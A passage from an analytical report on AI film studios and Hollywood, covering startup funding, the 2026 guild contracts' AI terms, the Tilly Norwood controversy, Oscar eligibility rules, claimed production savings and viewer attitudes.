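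The results are still uncertain. Creative Bloq described Utopai's projects as presold but named no distributors, prices or release dates. Its report is evidence of a sales plan and some early buyers, but it does not establish that Utopai had delivered either title or shown it to the public by late 2026.

Showrunner, from a company called Fable, is the more radical version. Peter Csathy, who writes The Media Brain, listed it among his honourable mentions as a platform that generates television. A company with its own platform could in principle charge viewers directly, with no executive to approve the script and no commission to pay. But Csathy reported no programmes, subscribers or income for Showrunner, so his listing doesn't show that the idea works. It is unclear what Fable had released or sold by late 2026. Most AI studios would also have to build an audience from scratch, and their lack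 of one already makes them hard to sell to a legacy studio.

### Why Runway can hire dealmakers and a small studio can't

Runway raised $315 million in February 2026 from investors including General Atlantic, Nvidia and Adobe's venture fund. The round valued the company at $5.3 billion, according to a person familiar with it cited in Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026). Three months earlier, Luma AI, which also builds video models, had announced a $900 million round. The Saudi company Humain led that round, which valued Luma at $4 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi’s Humain Backs AI Video Startup Luma at $4 Billion Value* (2025).

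Hollywood is one market among several for Runway and Luma, so they can turn down a poor offer. Neither company raised this money mainly to make films. Valenzuela said Runway would spend it on world models, which simulate how an environment behaves, and take them into new industries. Luma named robotics and education as possible uses alongside entertainment, and it will be the main customer of a large Humain data centre.

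AI companies also have income. By September 2026 Runway's sales were running at more than $200 million a year, according to TMTPost's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元*. The article put that at about $520,000 per employee, which implies a staff of a little under 400. In November Runway's co-chief executive, Anastasis Germanidis, forecast an annual rate of $450 million by the end of the year, Sacra reported.

If an experienced dealmaker costs $500,000 a year in salary and expenses, that is about a quarter of one percent of Runway's sales, but half the revenue of a five-person AI studio that earns $1 million a year from commercials. The small studio also has less work for a dealmaker, since it may sell one series every two years. Runway can keep its dealmaker busy with film companies, advertisers, cloud providers and investors.

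This is the practical reason for paying by commission. A studio that can't afford a salary can offer a percentage of a sale, and several studios can in effect share one manager, who takes the risk that some of them will sell nothing. Runway can also pay in stock, an advantage that a manager can't give a small studio. Lionsgate may find a stake in a $5.3 billion company attractive, but a stake in a five-person studio may never be worth anything.

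Some AI studios avoid the problem by taking money from a company that builds models. The Media Brain reported that Luma and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, back Jon Erwin's Innovative Dreams, which uses Luma's technology on its soundstage along with models from Google and ByteDance. Such a backer could introduce the studio to people in Hollywood for free, but it would also have an interest in which models the studio used.

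### The objection that small studios lose out

Direct deals suit companies large enough to make them. When Google negotiates with A24, each company can protect its own interests, but neither has a reason to consider whether the agreement will help a small studio in Toronto.

Callo, which sells software to independent filmmakers, made a similar complaint in *We're in a Content Generation Trap* (2026). It asked why Google had started with the most influential name in independent film rather than with companies that lower costs for everyone. Callo argued that the partnership would let DeepMind learn from A24's taste and would concentrate "predictive advantage inside a single gatekeeper". Callo offers its own product as the remedy, so it stood to gain from the argument. It was also writing about independent filmmakers in general, many of whom want nothing to do with AI studios.

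The complaint is partly convincing. Google will presumably want to sell any useful tools to other filmmakers eventually, so A24's head start may be short, but a small studio will still have had no part in deciding what the tools do. The $75 million is also hard to match, since it went to a company whose latest hit, *Backrooms*, had grossed $300 million worldwide.

Joanna Popper fears that five technology companies will take all of the financial gain, and that fear applies to legacy studios too. So far, money and shares have mostly gone the other way in these deals: Google invested in A24, Netflix bought Affleck's company, and Lionsgate received part of Runway. But those are single transactions, whereas a company that builds a video model can charge for every film that uses it.

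Whether Popper is right probably depends on how easily filmmakers can switch between models. Jonathan Yunger, whose company Arcana Labs offers several models on one platform, told TheWrap in 2025 that professional work needs "an ecosystem" rather than a single model. If that remains true, a studio can drop a supplier that raises its prices, and competition should keep fees down. But if one or two models become so much better that studios can't do without them, their owners can charge what they like.

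Popper's warning does little to strengthen or weaken the case for Collage. DeSario could negotiate a better fee from a buyer, or persuade the buyer to let the client keep some of the rights. He would have little influence over what Runway or Google charges for a video model, unless he had enough clients to ask for a group discount.

### Csathy's prediction of a purchase

In May 2026 Csathy predicted that at least one major Hollywood studio would buy an AI studio within 18 months (by November 2027). He cited Netflix's purchase of InterPositive as a sign that more such deals would follow. Csathy advises AI companies, so he would benefit if many of these deals happened.

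As of early December 2026, no purchase of this kind has turned up. Other companies have bought AI businesses since the prediction, but these don't fit it:

- WildBrain, a children's entertainment company, bought Personality AI, which made *Hey Peppa Pig*. It paid $11 million in cash at the start, plus shares and up to $58 million in later payments, as Lang (2026) reported in *WildBrain Acquires Kids GenAI Company Personality AI*.
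- James Cameron's Lightstorm bought Outsyders, whose AI technology it wants for making 3D films, according to Chitwood (2026), in *James Cameron's Lightstorm Acquires AI-Driven 3D Tech Company Outsyders*.

The closest example of what Csathy described is in Britain, where John Gore Studios, which is not a major Hollywood studio, has bought Deep Fusion Films, a Cardiff production company that specialises in AI and makes its own projects.

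Csathy still has almost a year and needs only one sale out of nearly 100 candidates, so he could easily turn out to be right. A sale would be a mixed result for managers. A founder who wants to sell might well value someone who knows the studios, but would normally hire a lawyer or an investment bank to handle the sale. The new owner would then decide what the AI studio makes, and its manager would probably lose a client.

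## The case against AI studios, and the terms their critics ask for

Many actors, writers and directors don't accept that Hollywood should buy AI-made work, as the people in the last two sections assume it should. Some want to keep it out of film and television altogether. Others would let it in if studios asked for consent, paid for what they used, gave credit and left people in charge. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the Directors Guild of America (DGA) bargain over this with the studios. Collage can do little to satisfy people who want no AI-made work, but it could choose clients who meet the others' terms.

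### Keeping AI out, or admitting it on terms

The two camps overlap, because a person can reject AI actors and accept AI scenery. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Natasha Lyonne wrote that every guild should boycott any talent agency that took on the AI-generated Tilly Norwood. Lyonne also co-founded Asteria, which is consistent with her call for a boycott if she objects to replacing actors with machines.

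The argument for exclusion usually starts with how the models were trained. SAG-AFTRA says Norwood was generated by a program trained on professional performers' work without permission or payment, as Pierrepont (2026) reported in *AI actor Tilly Norwood set for debut amid controversy*. On this view, anyone who buys an AI-made film pays the wrong people, and better behaviour in future won't compensate the actors whose work is already in the model. This is a serious objection to a model trained on films its maker had no licence to use, but a much weaker one to Marey, which was reportedly trained only on licensed material.

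Critics who would still refuse a film made with Marey usually argue that art should have a human author. SAG-AFTRA said Norwood has "no life experience to draw from, no emotion". The filmmaker Jeff Most, who sees uses for AI in effects and budgeting, told Pierrepont that screen acting depends on thoughts an audience can read in someone's eyes. Mozilla Foundation's *Imaginative Intelligences* describes a series of workshops in 2025 with 91 people from the creative industries and technology. Their discussions produced a more general argument that AI speeds up the work but removes the struggle and discovery that give it depth, and that people may not value something anyone can make instantly.

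This seems right about a film that someone generates in an afternoon. It is less convincing about an AI studio that rewrites a script for six months and throws away most of its shots, since that work also involves struggle and discovery. The workshops' participants didn't ask for a ban either. They wanted developers to rebuild AI around human purposes, so their position is closer to that of people who would accept AI under certain conditions.

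Critics of AI studios ask for fairly specific terms. Sean Astin, the president of SAG-AFTRA, has argued that credit and pay must follow the work that goes into an AI character. For an AI studio, this might mean asking an actor before copying her voice, paying her roughly what a day's recording would have cost, and naming the painters whose pictures trained a custom model. Each of these terms reduces the savings that make AI attractive, but a studio could meet them all and still make its film.

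The dispute over jobs is harder to settle through consent and pay. An actor can agree to let a studio use her digital replica, a computer-made copy of her face or voice, and be well paid for it. Her consent doesn't protect the jobs of the make-up artist, driver and camera assistant who would have worked with her.

### Job losses in Los Angeles

In the autumn of 2025, The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator* reported that Los Angeles had lost 41,000 entertainment jobs in two years. The article gave no source, so the number is a rough guide at best. No primary count of the losses since 2022 has been found, nor has a study that separates the losses due to AI from those due to fewer productions or work moving elsewhere.

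In their documents, the unions cite other causes first. In its summary of the 2026 writers' contract, the WGA attributes the strain on its health fund to rising medical costs and an "industry contraction" that reduced the number of jobs, and doesn't mention AI in that passage. The DGA (2026) announced that the studios' most senior managers had promised to lobby for a federal tax incentive for film and television. Such an incentive addresses the loss of productions to places with better subsidies and would do little about AI.

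The timing also makes AI an unlikely cause of the early losses. OpenAI only previewed Sora in 2024, so video models like it can't explain jobs that disappeared in 2022 or 2023. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that during the 2026 actors' negotiations, two studio sources described AI-generated performers as still hypothetical for the big studios. If they are right, few union actors can have lost roles to AI performers at those studios. Storyboard artists and effects workers may well have lost work to AI, but nobody seems to have counted them. AI probably accounts for a small share of the total job losses so far, though this is a guess from indirect evidence.

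The jobs argument is better as a forecast. Albert Cheng said Amazon could make films for a fifth of the usual budget. If it did, and each film employed a fifth as many people, Amazon would have to make five times as many films to keep the same number of people in work. It might not, and some of the money would go to computing instead of wages.

Eline Van der Velden, who created Norwood, says she is adding jobs. CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs* reports her claim that her small team has grown sixfold since she turned to AI. That may be true, but one company's hiring is weak evidence about jobs at its competitors.

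### What the 2026 contracts require

All three unions agreed four-year contracts in 2026 with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios and streamers. SAG-AFTRA's runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, and 91.4% of the votes were in favour, Screen Daily reported. The SAG-AFTRA contract has the most detailed AI terms of the three, partly because it treats digital replicas and wholly invented performers differently.

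A digital replica copies a real performer, who must normally consent and receive payment. The 2023 contract even covered prompts. If a producer uses an actor's name and features to generate a face with recognisably her eyes or mouth, she has a right to refuse, as SAG-AFTRA explained to its members. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the new rules, including these:

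- A replica that a producer makes from the film's own footage, without scanning the actor, gets the same protection as one made from a scan.
- A producer who uses a replica that already exists, such as one the actor owns, must pay at least the daily minimum. The actor also gets residuals, the payments for reuse, if a live performance would have earned them.
- On films that start shooting on or after 1 July 2027, a producer needs the actor's consent to use a replica for dubbing into another language.
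- During a strike, a producer may not use a replica where this needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.
- A producer who transfers ownership of a replica remains responsible for it, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and the new owner agrees in writing to follow the rules.

The last of these could put a small AI studio at a disadvantage. Suppose a legacy studio wants to transfer a star's replica to a five-person company to make a series of shorts. The union must not refuse unreasonably, but it could reasonably doubt that the company could pay for a serious breach. The legacy studio would then be liable for the company's mistakes, and might prefer to hire a larger one.

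The contract calls an invented performer a "synthetic" and defines the term narrowly. A producer must have created the character with generative AI for a role in which no human performer was hired. The character must look convincingly like a human performer without being recognisable as a particular one, and must have no human voice behind it. A cartoon animal therefore falls outside the definition, and so, apparently, does a lifelike AI character with a human actor's voice. An AI studio that makes animation may never have to deal with this rule.

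A producer who wants to use a synthetic in a human role must notify the union and bargain. Under the new contract, the synthetic must also bring "significant additional value" to the film, compared with both a human performer and a digital replica. Comparing synthetics with replicas, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that there is "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, a producer will find it hard to show that a synthetic adds much, because a replica of a consenting, paid actor could do the same job.

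The union had been expected to ask for more, a fee equal to what an actor would have earned, known as the "Tilly Tax". The studios wouldn't consider it. The two sides also didn't define "significant additional value", so an arbitrator may have to decide what it means, and can award damages greater than the wage an actor would have received. Crabtree-Ireland expects the process to take about a month. That is a real inconvenience for a producer who has booked a stage, but it is a small part of the time it takes to make a film, so the uncertainty about damages is probably the better deterrent.

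The WGA kept the AI rules that writers won in the 2023 strike. Under those rules a company can't treat AI as a writer or require a writer to use it, and must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. An AI studio may use a chatbot to draft an outline, but if a signatory company hires a union writer to turn that outline into a script, it must tell the writer that the outline is AI-generated.

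Directors gained control over generated pictures. The DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) says "footage is footage," meaning that the director directs it whether it comes from a camera or a computer. The employer must also consult the director before using generative AI in the creative elements of an episode. If a legacy studio hires an AI studio to generate half of a television episode, the AI studio's founders don't direct that half, which could be a shock if they are used to making whole films by themselves.

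*AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, a comparison of the contracts by the employment law firm Jackson Lewis, shows that all three unions also obtained some disclosure about AI training. A company that licenses writers' or actors' work to train a commercial AI system must notify the union and, if the union asks, discuss the licence, including any payment, but it doesn't have to get permission or share the money. For actors, the duty covers only systems open to the public, so a private model like the one Runway planned for Lionsgate in 2024 would seem to fall outside it.

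### Whether the contracts bind an AI studio that has not signed

A union contract binds only the companies that sign it, so whether one applies to a film depends on who is producing it. If a legacy studio hires an AI studio to generate shots for its own film, the legacy studio is the producer and must follow its union contracts. It will presumably pass the relevant duties on to the AI studio in their agreement.

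A finished film is different, because the contract imposed no duties on an AI studio that made it without union members and without signing anything. In the talent agents' summary, the 2026 AI terms apply to "producers" and don't mention buying a finished film from somebody else. A legacy studio can therefore probably buy a film with a synthetic lead without first bargaining over it. This is only an inference from a summary, though, and no union statement or legal ruling that settles the question has turned up.

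Many deals will fall between these two. A streamer might choose the story, pay for the production in stages and approve every episode, then call the deal a purchase. The union could argue that the streamer was the producer. An AI studio that wants to avoid this dispute should finish the film before selling it, but few five-person companies can afford to make a series before anyone pays for it.

Staying outside the contracts also limits whom a studio can hire, because SAG-AFTRA forbids its members to work for companies that haven't signed. An AI studio that wants a known actor, even only as a voice, will usually have to sign for that production. State law applies whether or not a studio has signed. Loeb & Loeb's *AI Issues with Talent and Production Roundtable*, a law firm's account of a discussion in July 2026, reports that many practitioners already draft non-union replica agreements with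 the requirements of California, Illinois and New York in mind.

### Tilly Norwood and the agencies

Van der Velden said in July 2025 that her company, Particle6, was talking to talent agencies about Norwood, according to Michigan Public (2025). Hollywood took little notice until late September, when she promised at an industry event in Zurich that an agency would sign Norwood, as TheWrap's *AI ‘Actress’ Tilly Norwood Will Be Signed by an Agency* reported. The actress Melissa Barrera hoped every actor would leave any agent who signed Norwood. According to Fortune, Emily Blunt heard the news during a podcast interview and appealed to the agencies: "Please stop taking away our human connection."

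Reports conflict on what happened next. About five weeks after Zurich, Van der Velden told The Ankler that the talks were continuing, but wouldn't say whether they involved CAA, WME or UTA. TheWrap wrote in March 2026 that agencies had "quickly shut the door". Later that year, the trade magazine FEED (2026) reported that Norwood had attracted interest from agencies since the backlash.

All of these accounts could be partly true, since an agency can refuse publicly while still being curious in private. None includes a signing, and very likely no agency had signed Norwood by early December 2026. Van der Velden had publicised even the talks, so she would very probably have announced a contract.

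Van der Velden ended up doing the job herself. Her company Xicoia was set up to create, manage and make money from digital talent, and it has hired Mark Whelan, a former Amazon Prime Video executive, Broadcast reported. In July 2026 Particle6 announced a feature film, *Misaligned*, with Norwood in the lead. Reuters' *AI actress Tilly Norwood to star in feature film* (2026) noted that nobody had cast the character in a film since its launch. Van der Velden says she turned down a feature with human actors because she wanted to keep Norwood in a separate "AI genre". Particle6 had no distributor or release date to announce.

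In *Misaligned*, Norwood plays an AI with no body and no childhood. Crabtree-Ireland had said that one reason a producer might give for using a synthetic is that the character is itself synthetic, so this is about as good a case as anyone could make under the union's rule. The filmmakers may not need to make that case, because human actors are also working on the film, and if one of them supplies Norwood's voice, the character would seem to fall outside the union's definition of a synthetic.

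Van der Velden now agrees with her critics on many points. She denies that Norwood copies anyone's likeness, and says her team went through about 2,000 images to find an original face, but she thinks AI companies should license and pay for their training data. On Norwood's website, Particle6 calls the character an "awareness project" and asks for rules on consent, likeness, credit and disclosure. That purpose is very different from finding Norwood an agent, although the site also has a page of merchandise.

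Particle6, the AI studio that owns Norwood, has also made AI effects for the BBC, Hearst Networks and Sky Kids. That work seems to have drawn no comparable protest, so a manager could reasonably conclude that an AI studio can sell effects without much trouble if it avoids artificial actors.

### Consent, control and conflicts of interest

In 2025, WME withdrew its clients from Sora 2 in a dispute over who gives permission. Chris Jacquemin wrote to the agency's staff that "artists should have a choice in how they show up in the world" (Lee, 2025, *WME opts clients out of AI video tool*). He withdrew them whether or not the owners of their films had opted out. If a studio let OpenAI use a superhero, the actor who played him would still have the right to refuse the use of his face.

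CAA has bought a stake of undisclosed size in Moonvalley. In The Ankler's *Why CAA Bet on This AI Startup*, Alexandra Shannon, CAA's head of strategic business development, described "core principles of consent and control." She doubted that anyone could reverse the spread of AI, so she wanted to support companies that protect performers' rights. The investment fits that aim, but it also means that CAA gains when filmmakers use Moonvalley's models, including on films that need fewer of CAA's clients. Licensed training data resolves the objection about consent but not the one about jobs.

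A firm that represents both performers and AI studios would face this conflict constantly. Suppose a streamer has money for one fantasy series, and the agency can offer either a live-action project with three of its actors or an AI-made one from a studio it also represents. The agency owes the actors and the studio an honest effort, but it can't make the best case for both. It also knows the lowest fee each actor would accept, which would be very useful to a studio trying to undercut them. If the actors bring in more commission, the agency could instead be tempted to favor them over the studio.

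Clients may also leave. Tubefilter's *There's now an AI talent studio for "hyperreal digital stars"* (2025) predicted that performers would leave WME or CAA in large numbers if either embraced AI talent. This is an opinion, and some evidence counts against it. CAA signed Lil Miquela, a computer-generated influencer, in 2020, and WME signed Toonstar, with no mass departure reported in either case. But Miquela didn't look convincingly human, and Toonstar gave one of WME's own comedians a cartoon, so an agency signing Norwood would be a better test of the prediction.

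A firm that represents only AI studios avoids the worst of this conflict of interest. DeSario can tell a buyer that a client's series is cheaper without live actors, and no other client of his is harmed. He would lose some of that freedom if he took on performers. His reference to "new types of artists" leaves room for an actor who wants to license a digital replica, and that actor might want a higher fee from an AI studio he also represents.

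DeSario's clients would also compete with each other. If a streamer wants one AI-made animated series and Collage represents four studios that could make it, he has to decide whose sample to send first. Ordinary managers have this problem too, and usually handle it by taking clients who differ from each other. Finding such clients may be harder among AI studios, because most of them can use the same models.

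Collage doesn't answer the critics by having no performers and a separate office, because they object to what AI studios do. It could partly address their objections by taking only clients who can show consent for every face and voice they use. Nothing in the account of its launch suggests that it has such a rule.

### The Kennedy framework and the Oscars

Kathleen Kennedy, the producer of *Jurassic Park*, has tried to find terms that filmmakers and technologists could both accept. She and Susan Ruskin, the dean of the American Film Institute, began holding private meetings in November 2023, just after the strikes. In August 2026 the group published its first proposal, which Rushfield (2026) printed in *First Look*. He had attended the meetings on condition that he keep them off the record.

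The group thinks that people use the word "AI" for too many things. It proposes three categories for the footage that ends up in a film:

- **Utility techniques** help with problems that have a more or less correct answer, such as removing noise from a recording or a stunt wire from a shot.
- **Human generative workflows** let artists use generative models inside professional software while controlling the results in detail.
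- **Machine generative** work comes from a prompt, and the model makes most of the expressive decisions.

The group believes that copyright generally protects the first two and probably not the third, so the categories could affect what a buyer owns. They would also help anyone who wants AI kept out of a film, by making a ban clearer and so easier to follow. *Heretic*, a 2024 A24 film, carried a credit stating that its makers had used no generative AI. The group notes that subcontractors on such projects are often unsure which features of their ordinary software they may use.

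Its example of a human generative workflow is *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a six-minute animated film directed by Connie He. Her artists painted the film's look by hand and trained small models on their own paintings. Animators then supplied rough movement for the models to follow, painted over whatever came out wrong, and trained the models again. A model generated every frame, but the artists could change any of them.

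About 45 people made those six minutes. Most AI studios are far smaller, and many presumably rely on prompts because they can't afford to work this way. Under the framework, much of their work could count as machine generative, even if they discard nine shots out of ten. The group considers prompts too imprecise, even when they include images, and gives less weight to selection and editing than a small studio would like. The studios that most need a manager could therefore fall into the worst category.

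The example also deserves some caution, because Google DeepMind's engineers supported the film and Mira Lane, a Google vice-president, took part in the group. Rushfield was not allowed to name all the participants, so it is hard to know who else had an interest. The proposal is not binding, and it deliberately leaves consent, training data and the effect on jobs for later. It does suggest starting with consent for machine-generated versions of actors, where the group thinks agreement is closest.

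The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences has rules that can make AI-generated work ineligible for an Oscar. Its *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 99th Oscars* (2026), which covers films released in 2026, allows only roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent" to compete for the acting awards and only human-authored screenplays to compete for the writing awards. The Academy can also ask for more information about how a film used generative AI and who its human authors were. Norwood's Instagram account had announced in March, "Can't wait to go to the Oscars!", according to NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026).

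The Academy's rules stop well short of a ban on AI. In *Most mainstream films already use AI*, Binns and Thomas (2026) point out that the Academy accepts that generative AI is already widespread and lets voters judge whether people were substantially in charge. An AI-made film with a human writer could still compete for best animated feature. A buyer who wants prizes would probably ask an AI studio for records of who wrote and performed what, and a manager could make sure the studio kept them from the first day. The rules don't apply to a studio that makes only television series, because the Oscars are for films.

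## Whether AI-made films cost less and find an audience

Buyers would probably tolerate a lot of protest if AI-made films cost much less and people still paid to see them. Producers have published striking cost figures, but nearly all come from companies that want to sell their method or attract investors. There is less evidence about audiences, and hardly any of it concerns ticket sales.

### *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi* and the $300 million comparison

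The largest claimed saving is for *Bitcoin: Killing Satoshi*, Doug Liman's thriller about the search for Bitcoin's inventor, with Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson. The producers put its cost at $70 million and said it would have cost more than $300 million to make conventionally, according to TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie*, which draws on two set visits in March 2026. That would be a saving of about 77%.

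Liman shot the film in 20 days in a former car showroom in West London. The crew wrapped the room in grey screen, because blue and green had given worse results in tests, and lit it evenly from above. The actors wore their real costumes and climbed plain stairs and platforms that stood in for sets. Oliver Scholl, the production designer, had started drawing and modelling the places the previous October. His team fed those pictures into an AI system, which generated the sets. In post-production, the system fills in the surroundings and lighting around each filmed performance. The producer Ryan Kavanaugh, who co-founded the film's production company, Acme AI & FX, would not name the software.

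This method removes only some of the costs of filming. The production doesn't have to fly a crew to Antarctica, build a temporary casino set or wait while electricians relight a scene, and it needs its stars for only three weeks. But it still pays for those stars, the script and the costumes, and it employs 55 AI artists during 30 weeks of post-production. At an assumed $2,500 a week each, the artists would cost about $4 million, a small part of the $70 million budget. The producers also counted 107 cast members, 100 people on the shooting crew and 54 others, which TheWrap considered fairly normal for an independent feature. No breakdown of the budget has turned up, so it is impossible to tell how much of it AI affected.

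The $300 million figure comes from Kavanaugh. He said the producers had budgeted a conventionally shot version with about 200 locations, "from Antarctica to Antigua to Vegas". He called that version "obviously unproducible".

If he is right, $300 million is a poor baseline, because savings should be measured against what somebody would otherwise have spent, and nobody was going to spend $300 million on this script. Without AI, the producers would have cut it to perhaps 20 locations, faked Antarctica with ordinary visual effects, or given up. If the 20-location version would have cost $60 million, the AI version costs $10 million more, though it has a lot more scenery. A baseline for a film nobody would have made is also easy to inflate, since every location added to the script raises the claimed saving but may barely change the cost of the AI film.

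Others in the film press had similar doubts. The A.V. Club's *Reports from Doug Liman's Big Gray AI Movie Box sound bleak* said most filmmakers would dismiss 200 locations as impractical. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* noted that $300 million budgets go to superhero films and *Avatar* sequels, and asked whether the figure was marketing for Acme's services. Acme does have services to sell, with ten more projects in its pipeline and a third studio under construction in New York.

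A more generous reading is that the $70 million paid for a film that the producers couldn't have made any other way. That would benefit the film without saving money, and it would bring in money only if audiences care about seeing 200 places. Acme planned to look for distributors at Cannes in May. On the schedule TheWrap described, post-production should have ended by about November, but no report of a sale or release has turned up.

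### How a film with 107 actors can be "fully generated"

The producers describe *Killing Satoshi* as the first "fully-generated, studio-quality AI feature film", although Gal Gadot acts in it. They presumably mean that AI generates the setting and lighting in every shot. A camera recorded the actors. "The performances are the performances," Kavanaugh told TheWrap, which reported that the producers would not alter them.

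The film blog World of Reel gave a different account, in which AI could also adjust the actors' lips, faces and body movements if needed. The plan may have changed after the film's announcement in February drew protests, or the producers may have different ideas of what counts as altering a performance.

Other films fit the phrase better. *Gods Don't Give Gifts* is a science fiction feature that opened in Los Angeles on 4 December 2026. AI made every image and human actors performed all the voices, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026), which retells reports by CBS News and The Hollywood Reporter. Even so, the musician Grimes appears briefly in person. The makers of *Dreams of Violets*, a drama about the killing of thousands of Iranians in the January uprising, call it both "live-action" and "completely generated". Here "live-action" can only mean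 that the film looks photographed.

Whether a production films its stars or generates its characters affects both its cost and its audience. Generating characters can save much more, because a production that films its stars has to pay them and can cut only its other costs. But generated characters also draw objections to artificial actors, and may run up against the union's rules on synthetics.

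### *Moses* in one week

Jon Erwin's *The Old Stories: Moses*, with Ben Kingsley, is a three-part companion to *House of David* and was shot entirely in the studio. Erwin told the AI on the Lot conference, "We prepped it in three weeks, and shot it in a week," according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*.

Erwin's company, Innovative Dreams, puts actors in front of large screens that show the scenery. *The Mandalorian* used the same arrangement, but its images took months to render beforehand. With generative AI, the crew can change the time of day or add people in the background almost immediately, while the actors are still on stage. The system also renders motion-captured performers. Luma (2026), which develops the tools with Erwin, said this lets filmmakers make editing decisions during the shoot.

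No cost for *Moses* has turned up, and the length of the shoot isn't enough to work one out. According to the Los Angeles Times, as quoted by the Catholic production company Family Theater, such a production would traditionally have taken months and several locations. A shorter shoot saves on wages, stage hire and hotels, but some of the work moves to the weeks before and after. Erwin says that *Moses* employed 600 people in Los Angeles, which suggests it wasn't especially cheap. It is a companion to a series he had already made, so it may also have reused costumes and designs that another production would need to pay for. Innovative Dreams plans to sell its services to other studios, which gives Erwin good reason to emphasise how short the shoot was.

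*Moses* is still better evidence than *Killing Satoshi*, because it has been released. Erwin shot it in March, and the first two episodes launched on 14 May, within about ten weeks of the shoot (Foust, 2026, *3 Reasons Families Will Love 'The Old Stories'*). For a streamer that wants a companion series out while people still remember the original, that speed could be worth paying for even if it saved no money.

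### Features for under $500,000

Staircase Studios AI has the boldest plan of the three companies. Pouya Shahbazian, a producer of the *Divergent* films, wants it to make films, series and games for less than $500,000 each. In its launch statement, the company promised more than 30 projects in three to four years, at close to major-studio quality. PetaPixel's *This Studio is Planning to Produce 30 AI-Generated Movies in Four Years* (2025) covered the launch in March of that year. The first five minutes of a feature, *The Woman with Red Hair*, were already online by then.

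The company also saves money on scripts. It acquired nearly 20 from the Black List, an annual list of admired unproduced screenplays, and Shahbazian calls such stories the industry's "most underutilized assets". The company said it would pay actors industry rates to voice every script.

Eleven months after the launch, Staircase Studios AI (2026) released *Christmas at Godfrey's*, a 12-minute YouTube film about an elf who works in a New York department store. More than two dozen artists worked on it, and SAG-AFTRA approved the film for its union cast. *The Woman with Red Hair* was still in production, and another short was scheduled next. No later release has turned up. At the slower pace in its plan, 30 projects in four years, Staircase would have finished about 13 by now.

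That test is unfair because the first film usually takes longest and projects may arrive in batches. But the $500,000 is still only a target, and no final cost has been found for any Staircase film. The target is also very tight. Salaries for five people at $100,000 a year would use all of it in twelve months, leaving nothing for actors or a composer. The plan can work only if a few people finish a feature within months or work on several at once.

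### Costs that the makers leave out

*Gods Don't Give Gifts* gives a better idea of the labour involved. Its director, Zack London, said that about 31 people worked on it and that the team worked 60-hour weeks for a year. No budget for the film has been found, but if all 31 had worked the full year for $100,000 each, wages would have totalled $3.1 million. That is low for a feature shown in cinemas, but about six times Staircase's limit.

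At the other extreme, Fountain 0's *“Dreams of Violets” to World Premiere at Tribeca Festival* put the film's cost at less than $2,000 for two months' work. Ash and Pooya Koosha, who had never made a film before, produced and directed it, and the Tribeca Festival accepted it for 2026. The figure almost certainly leaves out their own time, which a buyer ordering a second film from them would have to pay for. At $1,000 a week each, their wages alone would have come to about $18,000.

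Connie He, by contrast, told TheWrap that using AI had probably made her short, *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, more expensive than ordinary animation. Google employed her and supplied the models, so the admission was awkward, which makes it more believable than most statements about cost. Her team still did the animation and used AI to enhance it, so the AI was probably an extra step rather than a substitute. An AI studio that leaves the animation to the model should spend less but may make a worse film.

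AI probably reduces the cost of scenery and effects a lot, and the schedule for *Moses* supports that. How much it reduces a film's total budget is still unknown. The most useful comparison would be with a similar film by the same team, or with a budget that investors approved before anyone suggested AI, but neither has been found for any of these productions.

### What viewers tell researchers

In August 2026 Nick Rampe, a 22-year-old from Nashville, was watching Eli Roth's horror film *Ice Cream Man* when an animated segment began to look slightly wrong, and he realised it was generative AI. "It was really off-putting to me," he told Cheng (2026) in *Hollywood Is in Love With AI*. Social media users heavily criticised Roth after he admitted using AI in some scenes.

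For the same article, the research firm NRG surveyed Gen Z, people born from about 1997 onwards. *Поколение Z против «ИИ-помоев»*, a Russian account of the findings from Фильм Про, reports that nearly two-thirds of respondents thought it unacceptable to create main characters with AI, many were suspicious of AI in posters and trailers, and 39% expressed some interest. The sample size and exact questions have not been found, and both matter. For example, people would answer "Is it acceptable to replace a lead actor with AI?" differently from "Would you watch a cartoon if the artists had used AI?"

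Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure only approval, and people regularly watch things they disapprove of. The finding about main characters also applies to only some AI films. It is a bad sign for films starring Tilly Norwood but has little bearing on *Killing Satoshi*, in which Affleck plays the lead and AI generates the Antarctic setting. A buyer would learn more from a survey that described a particular film, including its cast and ticket price, and asked people whether they would see it.

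### Whether the label or the picture puts people off

Viewers might reject an AI film because it looks bad or because they know it was made with AI. Better video models should gradually improve how these films look, but they won't win over viewers who object to AI on principle.

An experiment could separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of the pictures. Researchers would show the same ten-minute AI-made film to 1,000 people, tell a random half of them that AI made it, and ask everyone for a rating and the most they would pay to see the rest. Since both groups would see the same pictures, any sizeable difference would come from the label. To measure the effect of the pictures, the researchers would also need a conventional version of the same film, which is expensive. No published experiment like this has turned up for a film or series.

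The available evidence is anecdotal. Rampe says he disliked the look of the segment before he knew what it was, but he is one viewer and was describing the scene some months later.

The Indian media company Jiostar made a whole season of a fully AI-generated series, *Mahabharat: Ek Dharmayudh*, which appeared in 2025. Stephan Vladimir Bugaj, who runs generative AI content there, acknowledged to TheWrap that viewers hadn't connected with it as the company had hoped. He didn't think the AI was the reason, saying "Indian consumers kind of don't care." Bugaj may be right that they don't mind the label, but he can't easily rule out that the AI made the series worse. A viewer who stops watching because a face looks wrong may just conclude that the show is bad. He also put China's market for AI-generated animation at $20 billion, so an AI studio that American viewers dislike might find customers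 elsewhere.

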